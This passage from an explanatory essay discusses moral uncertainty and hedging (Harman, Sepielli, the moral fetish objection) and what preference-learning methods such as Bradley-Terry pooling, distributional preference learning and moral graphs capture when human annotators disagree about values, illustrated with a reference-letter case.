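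They also give an example in which caution requires no sacrifice. A diner would enjoy risotto as much as foie gras, and thinks there is some chance that animal welfare matters. If she orders the foie gras, she risks doing wrong and gains nothing. It is hard to believe that she has no reason to prefer the risotto. It can also be hard to tell whether someone's uncertainty is factual or moral. A person may be unsure whether chickens are persons without knowing whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If only factual uncertainty mattered, she would have to find out which it was before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

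Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, instead contrasts moral facts, which are accessible in principle, with some ordinary facts that no one can discover. Ignorance of moral facts is therefore arguably no excuse. But the thousandth digit of pi is also accessible in principle, and, as MacAskill and colleagues observe, someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay no more than 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is 7.

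Harman's main argument is that if people ought to act on the probabilities they assign to moral views, then someone who is certain of a false moral view ought to act on it, and we can't blame him when he does. But we do blame a Mafia member who kills innocent people because he is sincerely convinced that loyalty to the family requires it. She concludes that what people ought to do usually depends on their beliefs about the facts and on which moral views are true, not on which moral views they hold. The slaveholder should stop because he knows that he is beating captive people. If friendship does count, certainty wouldn't excuse Anna either, since on this account her certainty may show that she cares too little about her friend.

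MacAskill and colleagues reply that moral uncertainty excuses only people who have done their best to find out what is right. That helps with the doctor's case, but Harman points out that the Mafia member may have thought about morality as much as most people do and listened to the arguments against him, and he still seems to be to blame. A better reply, from Sepielli (2017) in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, is that the rule should use the probabilities a person's evidence supports, not the ones he happens to have. Nothing supports the Mafia member's certainty, so the rule doesn't require him to kill. But this change makes the rule harder to use. If Anna's evidence supports some probability that loyalty matters, the rule requires her to consider loyalty, which she can't do if she doesn't see it.

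Sepielli also says that the rule describes a person's best attempt at doing what she has objective reason to do. This seems to be what Ben needs. "Write the right letter" is correct advice, but it doesn't help him choose one. Even if Harman is right about whom to blame, Ben still has to decide what to write while he is unsure.

### The friend and the calculation

Someone might still feel that a good person would respond to the man who needs the job rather than calculate. Weatherson develops a version of this objection from the work of Michael Smith, who argued that good people care directly about things like honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends. Someone who cares only about doing the right thing, whatever that turns out to be, has what Smith calls a moral fetish. Weatherson thinks people who hedge must have this motive. In his view, the woman who is almost sure that a cow's interests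 don't matter enough to rule out steak can't be refusing it for the cow's sake, so she must be refusing it for the sake of morality.

Sepielli (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, replies that people can care about something in proportion to how likely they think it is to matter. If the woman thinks the cow's interests might matter, those interests can move her directly, though less than if she were certain. The objection is weaker against Ben, who is sure that honesty and loyalty both matter and unsure only how much, so he can be thinking of his friend and the employer throughout.

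The objection has more force against Anna. If she adds a sentence about the dying parent only because Carla might be right, she isn't yet doing it for her friend. But MacAskill and colleagues argue that a person can care both about doing right and about the things that make actions right, and that someone who cared only about the second would be missing something. Caring about doing right can also lead someone to care directly about what makes actions right, as it did for the mother-in-law in Murdoch's example once she suspected she had been unfair.

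Ben also doesn't have to calculate while he is talking to his friend. He can use the table later to check whether he has ignored a serious risk because he thought it unlikely. He could not have filled it in without caring about his friend, because he arrived at the figure of 3 by thinking about how the letter would affect the man and their friendship.

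## What is learned when values are inferred from people who judge differently?

Anna, Ben and Carla can ask each other what they see in the case of the letter, but an AI system that learns from people like them often gets only their verdicts. *Annotators* are people whose recorded judgements developers or researchers use to train or test such a system. They may label a text, for example as "harmful" or "about loyalty", or pick the better of two chatbot responses. The developers then fit a model to predict these labels or choices. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way of training chatbots, they next train the chatbot to produce responses that the fitted model scores highly.

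Suppose a company is building an assistant that helps managers write references. It gives 100 annotators the facts about the missed check and two letters, one that discloses it and one that stays silent. Sixty choose disclosure and 40 choose silence. The standard *Bradley-Terry* model gives each letter a score, u, and assumes that people choose letter A over letter B with this probability, where exp(x) means e to the power x:

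P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)))

The disclosing letter's score has to be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to match the 60 per cent who chose disclosure. A gap of 0 would mean an even split, and 2.2 would mean nine in ten chose disclosure, so 0.41 looks like a mild preference that everyone shares.

Two very different groups could have produced it. In one, all 100 annotators are hesitant, and each would choose disclosure about six times in ten. In the other, 60 are as firm as Ben and 40 are as firm as Carla, and each always gives the same answer. If each annotator answers only once, the two groups can produce the same data. The company could tell them apart by asking everyone again, provided people didn't just repeat the answer they remembered. About 48 of the hesitant annotators would change their answer (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48), and none of the firm ones would. The difference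 matters because an assistant that always produces the higher-scoring letter will disclose every time. Hesitant annotators could accept that, but the 40 who are as firm as Carla would think it wrong every time.

The 60 votes for disclosure also don't show whether anyone saw a moral conflict. Suppose 30 came from people like Ben, and 30 from a version of Anna who never thinks about friendship. If the missed check were instead a late timesheet, the Bens would probably leave it out and the Annas would still mention it, so support for disclosure would fall from 60 to 30. If all 60 had been Annas, it would have stayed at 60. A model trained only on the first set of choices has no basis for predicting which result would occur.

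### What pooling does to preferences

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what a pairwise model learns when people's choices depend on *hidden context*, which is anything that affects the choices but that the model can't observe. It might be the annotator's identity, her mood, or how she understood the instructions.

In one example, a company trains a chatbot on feedback from high school students applying to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these customers make up 80 per cent of the total, and that reading about the grant causes each of them 1 unit of annoyance but gives each of the others 10 units of benefit. Including the information then has an average net benefit of (0.2 × 10) − (0.8 × 1) =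 1.2 units per customer. But four in five customers choose the response without it, so the model scores that response higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

The choices show which response each student preferred but not how much it mattered to her. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value of each option from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. So the company with the reference-writing assistant can't learn from a 60–40 split whether the minority cares three times as much as the majority. Giving more weight to strong preferences would have helped the low-income students, but the researchers note that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

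They also prove that, with more than two options, the fitted scores rank them in the same order as the *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each option by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others. Suppose the company adds the letter that mentions the missed check and explains that the man's parent was dying. Sixty annotators rank the plain letter first, the explanatory letter second and the silent letter last. The other 40 rank the explanatory letter first, the silent letter second and the plain letter last.

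| Letter | Votes against the other two letters | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the circumstances | 40 against plain, 100 against silent | 70% |
| Mentions the check plainly | 60 against explanatory, 60 against silent | 60% |
| Stays silent | 40 against plain, 0 against explanatory | 20% |

The explanatory letter wins, although 60 per cent of the annotators prefer the plain letter to it. The fitted model predicts that only 42 per cent would have this preference. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the same result with five people choosing between three colours.

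According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of this research, the Borda count favours consensus options and smooths over sharp disagreement. That may be welcome here, since the bargaining in Ben's imaginary parliament also favoured the explanatory letter. But if the company had never shown anyone the silent letter, the plain letter would have won by 60 to 40. Whoever picks the options can therefore change the winner by adding a letter that nobody ranks first. The 60 annotators could also change the winner by pretending to like the explanatory letter least. The plain letter would then win with an average share of 60 per cent, ahead of the silent letter with 50 and the explanatory one with 40.

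Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that pooling works well when the hidden differences amount to random noise of the same kind for every option. The model then ranks the options by their average value. Careless slips might be noise of this kind, but a lasting difference of character wouldn't be, because Carla's loyalty affects her view of the silent letter much more than her view of two letters that differ only in their layout.

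*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that the method does respect majorities if only one person labels each comparison. In that case, however, the data contain no disagreement about any particular pair. No set of scores can represent majority preferences that run in a circle, as they could in Ben's parliament, and the same article cites a finding that such circles become almost certain as the pool of annotators grows.

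*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reports that pooling differs from averaging people's choice probabilities by an amount that depends on how widely their preferences vary. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) examines how far the chosen option can fall short of the best one on average. In the worst case, the shortfall grows as people's choices follow their preferences more consistently. This is because someone who always picks her favourite of two letters doesn't show how much she prefers it, whereas wavering would show that the two are close for her.

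### What annotators disagree about

These proofs show what could happen if annotators differ in lasting ways. Researchers have to look at actual labels to find out whether annotators do.

*Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) tests whether chatbots treat demographic groups fairly. In preparation, three annotators independently answered several questions about 100 everyday dilemmas. In one, a teacher has seen a close friend, also a teacher, bullying students and must decide whether to report it. The annotators said which option would be better for the person described, here the friend, and which they would choose themselves. They made that choice once from the dilemma alone, and again after reading a bad consequence of each option.

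The table gives the researchers' results as *kappa*, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

| Question | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Which option is better for the person described? | 0.92 |
| Does the description cast that person as good, bad or neutral? | 0.71 |
| What should be done? (before reading the consequences) | 0.32 |
| What should be done? (after reading them) | 0.36 |

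Each pair of annotators agreed about what to do in only 65 to 69 of the 100 dilemmas. Carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason, because the same people agreed almost perfectly about who would benefit. Reading the same consequences hardly increased their agreement, which fits Smyth's doubts about how much disagreement shared facts would remove. But the annotators may have disagreed about how likely those consequences were, and we can't learn much about other people from three annotators. The study was not designed to measure their characters, so we can't determine from it whether the person who kept choosing to protect friends was especially loyal.

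Two other teams drew nearly opposite conclusions from the same set of labels, the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus. Twenty-three trained annotators had labeled about 35,000 tweets by the moral concerns they expressed (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity). Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, treated the disagreements as information about the annotators. They gave a standard language model an extra layer that adjusts its predictions for each annotator. The model's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 62.6 to 72.8 with the layer, and from 62.1 to 70.0 for loyalty.

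Part of this gain came from capturing how often each annotator used each label. A smaller version of the layer, with only three numbers per annotator for each moral concern, scored 66.8, and replacing those numbers with a record of these frequencies worked about as well. But an annotator's strictness could vary by moral concern. Two annotators had similar habits when labelling care but opposite habits when labelling fairness.

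Ren and colleagues had no data on the annotators' values, politics or backgrounds, so they could not say what these habits reflected. Someone who rarely marks a tweet as expressing loyalty may care little about loyalty, or may have thought the instructions required an explicit mention of it. The annotators also saw very different numbers of tweets, and some pairs of annotators had none in common.

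Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, used the same corpus and two others, with nearly 700 annotators in all, and concluded that annotators often miss moral content. They assumed that each text has a true label and estimated both the labels and each annotator's error rate from the pattern of answers. By their estimates, annotators missed 52.7 per cent of the moral concerns that were present, while three language models missed 19.4 per cent. The models had a higher false-alarm rate, at 16.1 per cent compared with 10.1 per cent for annotators. An independent expert reviewed some of the posts in which the models had found much more moral content than the annotators had, and sided with the models in most cases.

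The method assumes that there is a true label, so if two people have different ideas of what counts as loyalty, it has to treat at least one of their answers as an error. The expert's opinion helps, but it again raises the problem of how to identify a good judge. In one published example, somebody scolds another person for not calling the police about a stolen cat. No annotator found any moral language in the post, but Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models, marked it as expressing care, fairness and authority, the last because it appeals to the police. The annotators seem to have missed the concern for the cat, but it is much less clear that advising someone to call the police expresses a moral concern with authority.

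Researchers could test such cases by showing the annotators the post again with the suggested reading. An annotator who says "I hadn't thought of that" probably missed something, while one who says she did think of it but it doesn't count is disagreeing. Anna's two possible reasons for seeing no conflict differ in the same way.

It would be useful to know in advance which texts need this extra attention. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when annotators would disagree about the values behind political and social arguments. One argument supports a multi-party system because it would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator connected this with concern for all people, and another with achievement and personal security. Using four annotators' labels for eight common values, the researchers compared two approaches: predicting each annotator's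 labels and checking where the predictions differed, and training a model to predict disagreement directly.

The direct approach did far better, with F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the approach based on individual predictions and 0.51 for random guessing. The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers could balance the training data only for the direct approach. Still, it suggests that a model can learn which arguments divide people without learning what any of those people would say. A company could use such a model to decide when to ask more annotators or ask them for reasons.

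### Do annotators' traits explain their labels?

Some recent studies have measured annotators' traits as well as collecting their labels. In *PluriHarms* (2026), people rated how harmful various prompts to an AI system were. Their values, moral concerns, empathy and demographic backgrounds helped to predict their ratings, and some traits mattered in combination. Of these studies, *PluriHarms* gives the most direct support for the idea that a person's lasting dispositions affect what an AI system learns from her.

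Personality traits seem to matter less, at least for labels that aren't about morality. *P1SCO* (2026) compares annotators' Big Five scores with how often they marked texts as involving social dimensions such as knowledge or support. The correlations were small. More open annotators marked knowledge slightly more often, and more conscientious annotators marked support slightly more often.

*Who and What?* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about all such findings. It looked for links between features of a text and features of the annotator, including nationality, social status and moral outlook. One pattern, involving abusive language and annotators from Egypt, appeared in the first half of the annotators but not in the whole group. The researchers warn that a model that works well for one supposedly representative sample may not work for another.

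Other projects have collected detailed information about very few people. The five graduate students who labelled texts for *MFTCXplain* (2025) completed questionnaires about their moral outlook, their Big Five traits and "dark" traits such as psychopathy. The two annotators for *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) completed similar ones. With only two people, every trait on which they differ matches every difference in their labels perfectly, so we can't tell which trait matters. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) has a more promising design, with moral profiles for 57 students, activists and researchers who made 11,935 annotations of online comments about celebrities in controversies.

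If the links between traits and labels are usually weak, a company couldn't make its annotators represent a range of characters just by balancing their personality scores.

### What should developers do with the disagreement?

Developers can respond to disagreement in at least five ways. Each involves an assumption about whether disagreement is error and requires someone to decide whose character counts.

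| Response | Is disagreement error? | Who decides whose character counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Take a majority vote | Yes, on the losing side | Whoever recruits the annotators |
| Keep the whole distribution | Not necessarily | Whoever decides how to use it |
| Model each annotator | Not if it follows a stable pattern | Whoever picks the person to imitate |
| Ask for reasons and felt conflict | Sometimes, and reasons help to show when | Whoever assesses the reasons |
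| Favour values that people judge wiser | Often, or a misunderstanding | The participants, within limits the designers set |

A majority vote makes sense if annotators are mostly right and make their mistakes independently. If three annotators are each right 80 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. But people who share a disposition tend to make the same mistakes. If the company recruits its annotators from safety engineers, they may favour disclosure by 90 to 10, and hiring another thousand engineers won't reveal whether they undervalue loyalty. This can happen even if no one at the company has formed an opinion about loyalty.

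Developers can keep the whole distribution by recording that 60 people chose disclosure and 40 chose silence, then training the model to predict that split. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a version that gives each response a range of possible scores. They tested it on a dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs of responses for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. When they trained it on each half separately, the responses explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for one half and 77 per cent for the other. The figure fell to 53 per cent when they combined the halves, a sign that something hidden was affecting the choices.

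They then ranked responses by a very pessimistic estimate from each range instead of the average, so a response ranked badly if it might score very low on one of the two standards. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary model ranked the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 13.4 per cent for the best pessimistic version. The pessimistic version was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers (66.2 per cent compared with 68.2).

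A wide range of scores doesn't show why people differ. They may firmly disagree or be unable to make up their minds, and Siththaranjan and colleagues count both as hidden context. The share of annotators who choose silence is also not the probability that silence is right. If 40 per cent of a group thought it acceptable to humiliate trainees, that alone wouldn't justify giving their view 40 per cent of the delegates in a moral parliament.

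Someone also has to choose a rule for turning the distribution into a letter. The pessimistic rule gives a lot of influence to whoever objects most strongly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* examines *random dictatorship*, in which one person chosen at random decides. Nobody gains by lying about their preferences under this rule, and the 40 would get their way about 40 per cent of the time. But two managers who asked the assistant about identical cases might get opposite advice for no reason that either could accept.

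Modelling each annotator, as Ren and colleagues do, preserves more information. The company could then predict what Carla and Ben would each write, but it would still need to choose between them. When Ren and colleagues averaged the predictions for all 23 annotators to get a single label, the version that was best at predicting individuals became much worse at predicting the pooled label. They attribute this partly to using the model to predict how people would label tweets of a kind they had never seen.

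The company might avoid choosing between annotators by having the assistant imitate whichever one is most like the user. Carla would then get her own version of the letter. That respects her character, but she would never hear Ben's view, and a cruel manager would get a cruel assistant. The letter also affects the employer and the man's future colleagues, and nobody has asked them whose character the assistant should have.

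To ask for reasons and felt conflict, the company would add questions to the annotators' form. After choosing a letter, each annotator would say what she noticed, whether anything favoured the other letter, and what change in the facts would change her choice. The company could then treat Ben's and Anna's identical votes differently when training the assistant on new cases.

*Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* partly does this. Its annotators highlighted the words in a text that supported each moral label they gave it. Highlighting shows what a person noticed, but not how she weighed it or whether she was torn. Longer answers can mislead, because people often find reasons for a verdict after reaching it, and an over-scrupulous annotator may report a conflict about everything. A developer who discards verdicts with poor reasons must also decide which reasons are poor,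 and if he thinks loyalty has no place in a reference, he will discard Carla's verdict.

### Letting people vote on wisdom

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose a method that gives more influence to values people consider wiser. They define a value as a set of things that someone attends to when choosing and thinks are worth attending to as part of living well. "Honesty" is too vague to count as a value, because one person who values honesty may attend to how others could misunderstand her words, and another to whether she is speaking from the heart even when it is risky. Murdoch was also interested in what people attend to.

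Five hundred people, chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and political affiliation, tried the method. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a chatbot should consider when answering that question. If participants began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to. Ninety-seven per cent of participants ended up with a description of a value in the required form.

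Next, participants read short stories, also written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. The researchers define one value as wiser than another in a particular context if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second, for instance because the first clarifies what mattered about the second or balances it with other concerns. Whenever a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result, which they call a *moral graph*, had 85 values and 100 arrows.

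Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, a method first used to rank web pages. A value gains from each arrow that points to it, and gains more if the arrow comes from a highly ranked value. If people think that A is wiser than B and that D is wiser than A, D also gets some credit for the comparison with B. A value called "informed autonomy", from someone who had considered an abortion herself, rose to the top of this ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as some evidence that the method can find expertise without anyone deciding beforehand who the experts are, though the evidence is slight because it comes from one value on one question.

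About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and the same proportion thought the final graph was fair even if their own value didn't come out as the wisest. Three quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. This is good evidence that people would accept the method, but people can find a procedure fair even when it produces a wrong answer.

Klingefjord and colleagues think most conflicts between values are illusory. Some arise because a person has stated a slogan instead of a value, and others because two values suit different contexts. They think people can often resolve a real conflict by finding a third value that both sides consider wiser. They left about 4 per cent of conflicts unresolved and made no recommendation about them. On this view, much disagreement is a stage in learning rather than plain error or a permanent difference between people.

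The designers can't pick the wise people under this method, but they still have a lot of influence because they chose the questions and the definition of wisdom, and had GPT-4 write stories that made each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A reader might agree that the person in such a story had become wiser, and agree just as readily with a story in which someone changed in the opposite direction. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result. Each arrow also depends on a majority vote. If most participants have never depended on a friend's discretion, they may not see what Carla's value adds to Ben's.

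The chatbot's interview might show that Ben attends to what the employer is relying on, and Carla to what a friend may expect in the worst week of his life. A story could then describe a manager who learns to attend to both and writes the explanatory letter. Many participants would probably call that wiser, and Ben and Carla might agree. But the story wouldn't help if the employer's form allowed only a yes or no answer to whether the man had ever missed a check. If participants then split 60 to 40 over whether Ben's value or Carla's was wiser, the rule for drawing arrows would turn that split into a single arrow towards one of the two values.
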